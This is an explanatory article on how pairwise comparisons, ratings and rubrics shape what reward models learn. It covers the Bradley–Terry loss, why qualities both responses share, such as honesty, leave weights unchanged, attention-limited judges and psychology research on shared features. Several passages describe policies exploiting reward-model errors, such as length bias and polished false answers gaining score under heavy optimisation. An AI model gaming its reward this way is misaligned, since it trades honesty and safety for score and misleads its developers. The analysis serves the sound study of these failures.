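# How side-by-side comparison affects what reward models learn to value

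## How judgements of responses become a reward score

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score, meant to reflect how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful or honest answer, though most people can recognise one. The scores are based on judgements made by people or, in many recent systems, by another language model. Most of these judgements have been pairwise comparisons, in which a judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A judge who sees two responses side by side may attend mainly to their differences, so a quality that both share, such as honesty or safety, may count for little in the choice.

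### From sampled responses to a trained model

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned it. Ordinarily an engineer writes the rule that determines the reward. RLHF replaces that rule with human feedback (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023).

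*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the procedure to summaries of Reddit posts. The team started with a language model that could already write passable summaries. They collected several summaries of each post from this model and other sources, including summaries that Reddit users had written themselves. Hired labellers read each post with two summaries and picked the better one. The released dataset contains 64,832 of these choices. The team then fitted a reward model to the choices. Finally, they trained the summariser, called the policy at this stage, to write text that the reward model scored highly.

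Using a reward model saves human time, since a policy needs feedback on far more outputs than people could read. Developers can also test the reward model on its own before they train anything with it. During policy training, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the policy drifted from the model they had started with, to keep it from producing kinds of text the reward model had not been trained on. A simpler use of a reward model, called best-of-n sampling, requires no further training. Developers sample n responses, score each, and keep the one with the highest score.

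Either way the output inherits the reward model's mistakes, and heavy optimisation makes them worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with progressively weaker penalties for drift. Labellers liked the summaries better at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labellers' preferences. A small weighting error in a reward model can therefore grow in the policy. The study's reward models had one such error, a bias towards length. When a labeller had improved a summary with an edit that made it shorter, one of the reward models preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

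### One prompt, three kinds of record

Suppose a user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles. Answer A says in one sentence to mix bleach with a little vinegar, scrub, and rinse. Answer B recommends the same mixture and adds that the user should leave it on for ten minutes and dry the tiles afterwards to stop the mould returning. Both answers are dangerous because bleach and vinegar together give off chlorine gas.

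A judge who compares the two will probably pick B, which adds one line to the dataset, "B over A". That line records only which answer the judge preferred, not by how much, or whether the judge thought both were excellent or both unfit to send. The judge could well have produced the same line if both answers had recommended plain diluted bleach.

Alternatively, the judge could rate each answer on an absolute scale, say from 1 to 7. A might get a 2 and B a 3. The dataset then shows that the judge thought both answers were poor, as well as which one was better. Without the vinegar, the ratings might have been 5 and 6. But the ratings don't include reasons, and what a 3 means depends on the judge. A judge who has never heard of the chlorine problem will still rate both answers too highly.

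The remaining option is a rubric, a written list of criteria that the judge checks one by one. Here is a rubric of four items, with weights that reflect how much each ought to matter:

| Item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names something that removes mould | 1 | yes | yes |
| Says how long to leave it on | 1 | no | yes |
| Says how to stop the mould returning | 1 | no | yes |
| Avoids dangerous mixtures | 5 | no | no |
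| Total | 8 | 1 | 3 |

The total is a weighted sum of the item scores, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) writes as R(q, y) = w · φ(q, y), where q is the prompt, y the response, φ the list of item scores and w the list of weights. Unlike the other two records, the item scores show where both answers failed. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast between a pairwise choice, which "collapses all evaluation criteria into a single comparison", and item-by-item judging, which preserves which criteria a response met. However, a quality that is not on the list does not affect the total, and whoever set the weights decided the trade-offs before reading any answers.

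Checking which of two responses has the higher rating or rubric total gives a comparison, but the ratings and item scores can't be recovered from that comparison.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and the squared-error loss

To learn from the line "B over A", a developer needs a rule that connects two scores with a choice. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to response y on prompt x. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is then

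P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%; a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the difference in points between two players predicting how often one beats the other. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same 73% as scores of −1 and −2.

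Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become probable under this formula. For a pair in which the judge chose response y_w (the winner) over y_l (the loser), the loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

averaged over all pairs. If the reward model already puts the winner 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the winner 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the correction that training applies is almost three times as strong. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers have to set it by hand. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the work that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, shifted the scores so that answers written by their own labellers averaged zero.

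Ratings do not require a model of choice, because the reward model can aim at the number itself. A natural loss is the squared error,

loss = ( r(x, y) − s )²,

where s is the rating. If the judge gave a 3 and the reward model predicts 4.2, the loss is 1.44. Each response enters the calculation alone, and a reward model that scored every response a point too high would have a larger loss for it.

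### Why comparison became standard

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that human comparisons could train modern neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, then chose the better one, marked them as equal, or declined to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 choices, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour.

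Their main reason for preferring comparisons was that people found it much easier to be consistent in them than in absolute scores. Scores require all labellers to use the same scale, but one labeller's 5 may be another's 3. A labeller's own scale may also drift, so that after fifty bad answers a mediocre one can look like a 5. Choosing between two responses doesn't require a common scale. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adds that a labeller may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer.

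Comparisons are also easy to collect in bulk, because ranking several responses gives a comparison for every pair. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, so each ranking contained 6 to 36 pairs.

This argument is sensible, but the early papers offered little evidence for it. Christiano and colleagues said they had noticed the gain in consistency but gave no figures. Their experiment replaced the human judge with a program that knew the true reward and supplied either exact totals or choices. The reward model learned much better from choices on the robot tasks, probably, they thought, because the rewards varied so widely in size. Neither kind of data was consistently better on the Atari games. Because no person judged anything, the experiment shows how well a learning algorithm can use each kind of data, but leaves open whether comparing responses improves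 human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues addressed the matter in a footnote that cites earlier work on evaluating dialogue. Greater consistency also wouldn't establish greater accuracy, since a judge who always picked the longer response would be perfectly consistent.

The InstructGPT project collected all three kinds of judgement on the same responses. Labellers first took the responses one at a time, giving each an overall rating from 1 to 7 and answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked the whole set. The team trained the reward model on the rankings and used the ratings and yes-or-no answers to evaluate the finished models. They dropped ties from the training data, so the reward model learned nothing from pairs that a labeller found equally good or equally harmful.

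### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

Reward models are still usually trained on comparisons. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings as secondary data. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) likewise describes a reward model trained on Bradley–Terry-style preferences as the typical basis for alignment. Some labelling screens let the judge record how much better one response is, for instance on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", but developers usually reduce the answer to a chosen and a rejected response before training.

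Several developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that reasons about responses in words before it scores them. The one used to train NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reads two responses together, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and adds a ranking from 1 (the first is far superior) to 6 (the second is). The ranking matters only when the helpfulness scores are equal. If both responses get a 4 and the ranking is 2, for example, the first rises to 5.5 and the second falls to 2.5. The policy produces 16 responses per prompt. NVIDIA's researchers arrange these in a circle and compare each with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. They then average the two scores that each response receives. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compared all pairs.

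Others have moved towards rubrics. For tasks whose answers are hard to check, DeepSeek's report on *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes replacing conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and using the policy itself as the generative reward model. Part of the appeal is practical, since a verdict on a pair is awkward to use in policy training, as *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) points out. The paper's judge scores each response alone against a rubric, and on average it agreed with known preferences more often than rubric judges that compare pairs. The paper also found that better agreement with preferences did not always produce a better policy. This is a reason for caution, because agreement with pairwise choices is a common measure of a reward model's quality.

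Training a judge to score responses individually can still involve comparisons. The judge in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) scores one response at a time, but it is rewarded during training for reproducing the order found in pairwise preference data. Liu and Wang used preference labels to filter their judge's training examples. If comparisons distort or omit something, these newer systems may inherit part of the problem.

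### Two possible faults

A feedback format combines two decisions, either of which could cause problems: what the judge sees and what the judge writes down. These decisions can be made independently. For example, the helpfulness scores in *Nemotron 3 Nano* are ratings, but the reward model produces them with a competing response in its input.

Seeing two responses together may change how much weight the judge gives to each quality. Suppose a third answer to the mould question, C, recommends diluted bleach on its own in one plain sentence. A judge who read B and C separately might well rate C higher because it is safe. Seeing them together, the same judge might pick B, because its extra steps are obvious while the chlorine takes a moment's thought to notice. The label would then misrepresent what the judge cares about, and a reward model that fitted it perfectly would learn the wrong preference.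 Lambert notes more generally that every interface shapes the preferences it captures.

The other possible fault is that comparison data may lack information even when the judge weighs everything perfectly. An ideal judge who has to choose between A and B correctly picks B, but the label does not record the danger in both answers, because anything that adds equally to both scores cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss. Other pairs, such as B against C, could supply the missing information, and so could ratings.

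The two faults call for different evidence and remedies. To find out whether comparison changes a judge's weights, researchers must have judges assess the same responses together and separately. If it does, showing responses one at a time might help. To find out what the data leave out, researchers can use algebra or a simulated judge that never errs. The remedy for those gaps is to collect other pairs or other kinds of label, whether judges see the responses together or separately.

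Instructions can also change how much weight labellers give each quality, regardless of format. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing the training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluations. An experiment on formats therefore has to give labellers the same instructions in every condition.

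## What comparison data leave undetermined, even with a perfect judge

A reward model can learn the wrong values even from the choices of a judge who understands both responses completely and weighs every quality properly, because some of the judge's values may never affect a choice in the dataset. This is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum of qualities.

### Why a shared quality leaves its weight unchanged

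We can write the score as r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), as in the rubric formula, where φ_k is the amount of quality k in a response and w_k is the weight on that quality. For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, the difference in quality k is d_k = φ_k(x, y_w) − φ_k(x, y_l). The winner's score minus the loser's is then Σ_k w_k d_k, and the Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ of that sum.

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes:

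∂loss / ∂w_k = −(1 − p) d_k,

where p is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the judge's actual choice. The factor (1 − p) is the same for every weight, so the weights move in proportion to the differences d_k. If both responses have the same amount of a quality, d_k is zero and its weight stays put. It makes no difference whether both responses were excellent or terrible in that respect, or how many such pairs the developer collects.

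In the mould example, answers A and B differ on two of the four rubric items, soaking time and stopping the mould's return. When the judge picks B, the weights on those two items go up. The weight on avoiding dangerous mixtures doesn't change, because both answers contain vinegar. Comparing B with C, the plain answer that recommends diluted bleach alone, would change that weight. C's rubric total is 6 and B's is 3, so a judge whose choices follow these totals would pick C about 95% of the time, and each such choice would raise the weight on avoiding dangerous mixtures.

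Real reward models don't start from a list of qualities. Developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a weighted sum of the final layer's activations, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. The derivation holds for the weights in this sum as long as the activations stay fixed. But training changes the activations too, and no single activation need correspond to honesty. The two-feature example below is therefore a limiting case of what happens in a neural network.

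### An example with honesty and polish

Suppose the judge's true score for an answer is 4 × honesty + polish, where honesty is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a false one, and polish runs from 0 to 3. An honest answer then always scores higher than a false one. Every training pair consists of two honest answers, one a point more polished than the other. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge will prefer the more polished answer 73% of the time.

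The reward model starts with both weights at zero, so p is 0.5 for the first pair. If the more polished answer wins, the gradient is −0.5 for polish and zero for honesty. Over many pairs, the polish weight settles at 1, where the predicted share of wins matches the observed 73%. The honesty weight stays at zero, and would have stayed at 0.3 if it had started there. No reward model could predict these choices better, and testing on new pairs of the same kind would not reveal a problem.

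A judge who never wavered would reveal even less about how strong a preference is. Always choosing the more polished answer is consistent with any positive weight on polish, and the fitted weight would keep growing as training continued. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues point out in *ResponseRank* (2025) that the strength of a preference has to come from generalising between comparisons or from some additional signal.

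Now suppose the policy can also write false answers:

| Answer | Honesty | Polish | Judge's score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and honest | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Polished and false | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The reward model predicts that the judge would pick the false answer over the honest one 88% of the time, but the judge would actually do so 12% of the time.

How far this affects the policy depends on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhao derives the policy that best trades the score against that penalty:

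π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting policy, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting policy writes the polished false answer once in 10,000 attempts and the plain honest one otherwise. A dataset of a thousand pairs would probably contain no false answers. Optimisation raises the false answer's frequency to about 7 in 10,000 with β = 1, and to 69% with β = 0.2.

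*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that when the true reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard fit converges, but a policy trained on the fitted reward can still fail. A pessimistic version, which lowers a policy's score where the data leave its reward uncertain, produces better policies, but only if the data cover good responses well enough.

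### Scores for different prompts, and what ratings add

Comparison data have another gap, which exists whatever the architecture of the reward model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Zhao shows that a developer can therefore add any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt, because it cancels in the gap:

[ r(x, y_w) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y_l) + c(x) ] = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

The amount added to the score of every response to a prompt can differ from prompt to prompt, say +10 for the mould question and −10 for a request for a poem, without changing the probability of any choice between two responses to the same prompt. A score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another therefore doesn't show that the first response is better.

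This freedom to add c(x) is harmless when a policy only chooses among responses to one prompt. In Zhao's formula, adding c(x) multiplies every response's term by the same factor, and dividing by Z(x) cancels it. But it matters if a developer wants to block every response below a fixed score or pick the best responses across different prompts. The missing honesty weight is a more serious problem because honesty can vary among responses to the same prompt.

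Ratings would not have recovered the honesty weight either if every rated answer were honest, because the data would not show how a rating changes when honesty is absent. Suppose a reward model for ratings computes r = b + w_h × honesty + w_p × polish, where the intercept b is a constant added to every score. If every rated answer is honest, the ratings equal 4 + polish, and the data determine the sum b + w_h = 4 but not how it is split. An intercept of 4 with no weight on honesty fits perfectly, and so does an intercept of 0 with a weight of 4. Both versions give the plain honest answer a score of 5, but the first gives the polished false answer a 7, while the second gives it the correct 3.

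The formats come apart when honesty varies between prompts but never within a pair:

| Prompt | Honesty of both answers | Polish | Ratings | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 and 2 | 5 and 6 | More polished answer preferred |
| Second | 0 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | More polished answer preferred |

The comparisons contain no trace of honesty. In the ratings, answers with equal polish differ by 4 points, which is the honesty weight.

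That advantage depends on the rater using one scale for both prompts. A rater who graded each answer against other answers to the same prompt might give 5 and 6 for both prompts. A developer who subtracted each prompt's average rating, to correct for lenient and severe raters, would also remove the honesty difference. And if false answers occur mostly on hard questions, and raters mark hard questions down, the fitted weight for honesty will partly reflect difficulty.

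Developers can also combine comparisons with absolute judgements. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models the quality of each response as an average and a spread, and comparisons alone cannot determine either. The paper proves that adding two absolute judgements per response, on whether its quality exceeds a lower and a higher threshold, determines both for the kinds of response the data cover. A simulation recovered both, as the proof predicts.

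### How far the argument applies to real training

Ignoring a shared feature is rational when the only task is to choose between the two responses. The chlorine will be there whether the user follows A or B, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Whether people also ignore shared features when they should count them is an empirical question. The error arises later, when a developer uses the score on responses that differ in ways the training pairs did not.

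Real datasets are also more varied than the example. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public helpfulness data, using GPT-4 to label which response in each pair had each of 24 properties. The estimates of how much each property mattered were mostly only weakly correlated, which suggests that the pairs varied enough to tell the properties apart. The main exception was explicit and implicit agreement with the user, which are closely related.

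*DCRM* (2025) listed truthfulness as one of the qualities in which the two responses in a training pair differed. It also found that the model's outputs changed after training in a similar mix of ways to how the chosen responses differed from the rejected ones. So comparison data can teach a model about truthfulness when the paired responses differ in it.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) bounds the error in a learned score using a quantity called connectivity. For a weighted sum, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. It roughly measures how much the responses in a pair differ along the direction in which they differ least, and the error bound is inversely proportional to it. In the honesty example, connectivity is zero, so there is no guarantee. If one pair in a hundred differed in honesty,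 and polish varied more and independently of honesty, connectivity would be about 0.01 and the bound would be a hundred times looser than if every pair differed in honesty.

They also measured connectivity on real data. Using 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, they trained a weighted sum on the fixed activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested all four reward models on responses from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback:

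| Training data | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Learned score gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

None of the datasets had zero connectivity. SHP produced a better reward model than the first two despite its smaller score gaps, which fits the theory. But the dataset with the lowest connectivity did not produce the least accurate reward model, and four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of a mismatch in subject. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests.

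The rejected responses affect what a reward model can learn. If they are all obviously bad, Zhao notes, the model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusal but nothing about subtle truthfulness. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, connectivity fell when the rejected responses were either much too easy or much too hard to beat. Even when two responses differ in honesty, the comparison may not show how much weight honesty had. In Zhao's example, the judge prefers a long, cautious answer to a medical question over a short one that omits a vital caveat. This doesn't show how much of the preference was due to caution and how much to length.

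Neural networks reduce the problem by generalizing across prompts. Sun (2024) observes in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that very few of the possible responses are ever compared. Reward models therefore depend on the network representing similar responses in similar ways. If judges reject invented citations in history answers, the network may score them lower in medical answers too, even if no medical pair contained any. This generalization requires some pairs that differ in honesty or in something closely related to it. Relying on a related feature can also cause errors, since a network that learned to reward citations because honest answers tended to have them could give a high score to a false answer with many citations.

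### What developers lose by discarding ties

When a judge calls two responses equally good, that is evidence that their scores are close. InstructGPT's developers dropped these pairs from training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that Llama 3's developers also discarded pairs with similar responses.

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow ties, but a 1967 extension by Rao and Kupper does. It assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold α. The chance that A wins becomes σ( r(A) − r(B) − α ), the chance that B wins is the same with A and B swapped, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. With α = 1.1, equally good responses tie half the time, and responses 2 points apart tie about a quarter of the time. Fitting this formula to a tied pair pulls the two scores together.

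Ties can therefore reveal trade-offs. If a more accurate answer ties with a better-written one, the two advantages are worth about the same to the judge. *EditReward* (2025), on judging edited images, describes such ties, where one image follows the instruction better and the other looks better. But ties cannot recover the weight of a quality that both answers share equally. The gradient for a tied pair is still proportional to d_k, which is zero for safety when both answers are equally dangerous, so the tie leaves the safety weight unchanged.

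Discarding ties also makes preferences look stronger than they are. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were most common between closely matched models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. Forcing judges to pick a winner doesn't solve this. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that a reward model trained on forced choices will misstate the strength of judges' preferences if they would sometimes have declared a tie.

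The case for keeping ties is firmer in theory than in measured results from trained models. *SoliReward* (2025), on video generation, argues that training only on wins and losses lets scores among good videos vary arbitrarily, and that a generator then exploits scores that are high by accident. It proposes a loss that pulls the scores of good videos together. But when Chen and colleagues added near-ties to ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs without a separate reward model, translation and summarisation got worse, though the policies stayed closer to their starting points. A loss designed for ties avoided this drop in performance. *RENEW* (2026) compared training with and without exact ties in three simulated puzzle tasks and found only small, inconsistent differences.

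### Judges who notice only part of a difference

So far the judge has been perfect. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers one with limited attention and asks what the choices would then reveal. The model concerns the log odds of a choice, ln( p / (1 − p) ), where p is now the chance of choosing one response over the other. Under Bradley–Terry the log odds equal the score gap. In Xing's model they equal

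default + attention × considered gap.

The considered gap is the difference in value that the judge would find after taking everything relevant into account. Attention is a number, zero or above, that can vary from pair to pair. The default covers whatever sways the choice regardless of that gap, such as the order of the responses, their format or how noticeable some feature is. Xing motivates the formula with economic work on rational inattention, the idea that people examine things only as closely as seems worth the effort, but does not derive it strictly from that theory.

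In the comparison between the safe answer C and the dangerous but more detailed answer B, C's considered advantage is 3 points. With full attention (a multiplier of 1) and no default, 95% of judges choose C. With a tenth of that attention, the log odds fall to 0.3 and only 57% choose C. Adding a default of 1 in favour of detailed answers lowers the share to 33%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the 57% result would estimate a gap of 0.3, the same as for two answers that really are almost equally good. Xing calls the comparison between C and B "hard because hidden" and the one between nearly equal answers "hard because close".

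The formula applies one multiplier to the whole gap, so it can't represent how much attention a judge pays to each quality. It can account for a judge who sees the extra detail and misses the chlorine only through the default. The model therefore describes the worry about salient differences only loosely, though its results show what such a judge could do to a reward model.

If a single set of scores explains all the choices, the log odds around any loop of comparisons must sum to zero, because (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. Checking this sum is called the cycle test. If the judge pays equal attention to every pair, the scores are only rescaled and the sum stays at zero, but unequal attention generally makes it nonzero. Passing the test does not prove that the judging was careful, because a consistent preference for a familiar format adds a fixed amount to the score of each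 response that uses it, which also leaves the sum at zero.

**A reversed ranking.** Xing gives an example in which every majority is right and the fitted ranking is wrong. Responses A, B and C have considered values of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and judges see each pair equally often. At one of the scales that Xing considers, the figures are:

| Pair | Considered gap | Attention | Choose the better response | Share predicted by the fit |
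|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

No set of scores can reproduce these shares. The best Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first, giving A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B benefits because its advantage over C was obvious, while A's larger advantage over C was hard to see. More votes would not help, since the fit already uses the exact shares. The result also depends on which pairs the judges see. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward changes with the distribution of responses that the developer samples.

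**Choices cannot separate value from attention.** A response chosen 60% of the time has log odds of 0.4. That could reflect a value gap of 0.4 at full attention, a gap of 4 at a tenth of full attention, or a gap of 1 in the opposite direction, outweighed by a default of 1.4. Xing proves that for any set of values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. A larger reward model or more data of the same kind can't distinguish these cases without outside knowledge of attention or defaults. Even when attention is known, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires roughly a hundred times as many labels.

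Xing looked for cycles in Chatbot Arena votes, dropping ties (31% of the comparisons) and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise (p = 0.008). This is evidence against a single set of scores, but the departure is small, and the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06) when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also come from many people and prompts, and mixing them can produce cycles even if everyone pays full attention. The estimated excess was largest for coding and absent for mathematics. Since mathematical answers are also hard to check, attention is at best a partial explanation.

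Response times might help to separate value from attention. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements of which of two bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for equal bars to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. *ResponseRank* trains reward models to treat faster choices as stronger preferences. In simulations with artificial response times, it matched the standard method with 61% to 83% as much data. The approach could fail when an answer has a hidden flaw. A judge who never notices the chlorine may pick B quickly, and the reward model would then learn a strong preference for the dangerous answer.

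### Priorities that no single comparison can express

Some values concern a system's behaviour as a whole. Someone might want a chatbot that reviews political essays to be equally strict with every side. Shown a harsh and a gentle review of one essay, that person can't say which is better without knowing how the chatbot treats other essays. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) call such priorities inseparable, with examples including proportionality and equal treatment. They prove that a learner can't detect the most strongly inseparable priorities from pairwise choices, even if it allows for them in advance. Rating a single review would have the same limitation.

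Flanigan and Si also distinguish two reasons for indecision that a forced choice does not record. A person may have no reason to prefer either option, or may have strong reasons for both, as in a choice between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when people did not specify which kind of indecision they had.

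## Choosing between options that share good or bad features

A person choosing the better of two options can usually ignore their shared features, since equal amounts cancel, just as they do in the Bradley–Terry loss. But ignoring shared features doesn't work when the person also has to judge whether either option is good. Since the late 1980s, psychologists and marketing researchers have tested whether people still ignore shared features when making that judgment. Their participants mostly read short descriptions of things like cars, holidays, jobs or college courses, which are much simpler than chatbot answers.

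### Tversky's contrast model

The experiments grew out of a theory of similarity. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treats every object as a set of features. If A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A).

Here A ∩ B contains the features that both objects have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Only common features count if α and β are zero, and only differences count if θ is zero.

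Tversky proposed that people give more weight to common features when they judge how similar two things are, and more weight to distinctive features when they judge how different they are. Suppose a famous pair of countries has 10 common and 8 distinctive features, while an obscure pair has 4 and 3. If people judge similarity by doubling the common features and subtracting the distinctive ones, the famous pair scores 2 × 10 − 8 = 12 and the obscure pair 2 × 4 − 3 = 5. If they judge difference by taking the distinctive features and subtracting half the common ones, the famous pair scores 8 − 5 = 3 and the obscure pair 3 − 2 = 1. The famous pair is therefore judged both more similar and more different than the obscure pair.

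Two groups of 30 students gave roughly this result when they compared such pairs. In one group, 67% said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In the other, 70% said that the two Germanys were more different. Over 20 sets of countries, the two percentages added up to 113.5 on average. The sum would have been 100 if common features had counted equally in both tasks. In *Asymmetries of comparison*, Aguilar and Medin (1999) later had students list the features that came to mind while they rated pairs of words. Common features made up 32% of the lists when the students rated similarity, but only 19% when they rated difference.

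Choosing between options seems to be more like judging how they differ than judging how similar they are. *The Role of Expectations in Comparisons* (Ritov, 2000) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people give distinctive features relatively more weight when they form a preference.

Sometimes a shared feature doesn't come to mind at all. *Comparison and choice* (Medin, Goldstone and Markman, 1995) describes an experiment in which people compared drawings containing small circles. People typically mentioned the difference when one drawing had only white circles and the other had a black one, but when both had only white circles, they seldom listed this as a similarity.

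The other examples people see can also affect their judgements. Tversky had people rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, and the ratings were higher on average when the list mixed European with American pairs than when every pair came from the same continent. He argued that being European doesn't distinguish any of the countries in an all-European list. Labellers might likewise hardly think about honesty when every answer in a batch is honest, and start to value it once the batch includes a few false ones. However, these experiments didn't test judgements of honesty, and they measured similarity rather than preference.

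### Unique good and unique bad features

To study preferences, Houston, Sherman and Baker used two kinds of pair. In a unique-good pair, the options share their bad features and each has good features of its own. In a unique-bad pair, they share their good features and each has its own bad ones. Here is an example with flats, counting every good feature as +1 and every bad feature as −1:

| Pair | Both flats | Only the first | Only the second | Total for each flat | Total without shared features |
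|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique good | Noisy, dark | Garden, big kitchen | Balcony, new bathroom | 0 | +2 |
| Unique bad | Cheap, central | Noisy, dark | Damp, cramped | 0 | −2 |

All four flats are equally good on this count. But someone who cancels the shared features will find both flats in the top row attractive and both in the bottom row unattractive. Cancellation doesn't favour either flat within a pair, so a dataset that records only choices would not reveal it.

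Whether options share their good or bad features should affect whether people choose at all. In *The Effect of Common and Unique Features in Consumer Choice*, Dhar and Sherman (1996) let people choose from a pair of options or put off the choice. More people chose when the options had unique good features than when they had unique bad ones. In another study, people chose from a pair and could then switch to a new option with both unique good and unique bad features. They were more likely to switch if the options in the first pair had unique bad features.

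Houston, Sherman and their colleagues built these ideas into the cancellation-and-focus model. The model also predicts that people will feel less torn before choosing from a unique-good pair and more satisfied afterwards, and the researchers' experiments supported both predictions.

For a labeller, the closest equivalent to walking away is saying that neither answer is fit to send. Both mould answers recommend bleach with vinegar. A labeller who ignored this danger because both answers share it might pass B as a good answer for its advice about soaking and drying. That labeller would be right to choose B over A but wrong about B's quality.

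With more than two options, cancellation can change the choice itself. In a third study, Dhar and Sherman made one option more attractive by changing the context so that its good features looked unique. InstructGPT's labellers ranked whole sets of answers, so an answer's merits could have looked common or rare depending on the other answers, although nobody has shown that this affected the rankings.

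### Which option people read second

The "focus" in the model's name refers to an effect of order. In experiments described by Medin and colleagues, Houston, Sherman and Baker (1989) asked participants which of two people, holidays, cars or other things they preferred. Participants tended to pick the option they had seen first in unique-bad pairs and the one they had seen second in unique-good pairs. The explanation is that people check the second option's features against the first's, so they notice the features, good or bad, that only the second has and often overlook those that only the first has.

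Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and Gibson (1991) found this effect when the unique features belonged to different dimensions, as when one car has a comfortable interior and the other a good stereo. It disappeared when the features were different values on the same dimension, such as high and low fuel consumption. This limit matters for reading two answers to the same question, because they will usually differ in both ways.

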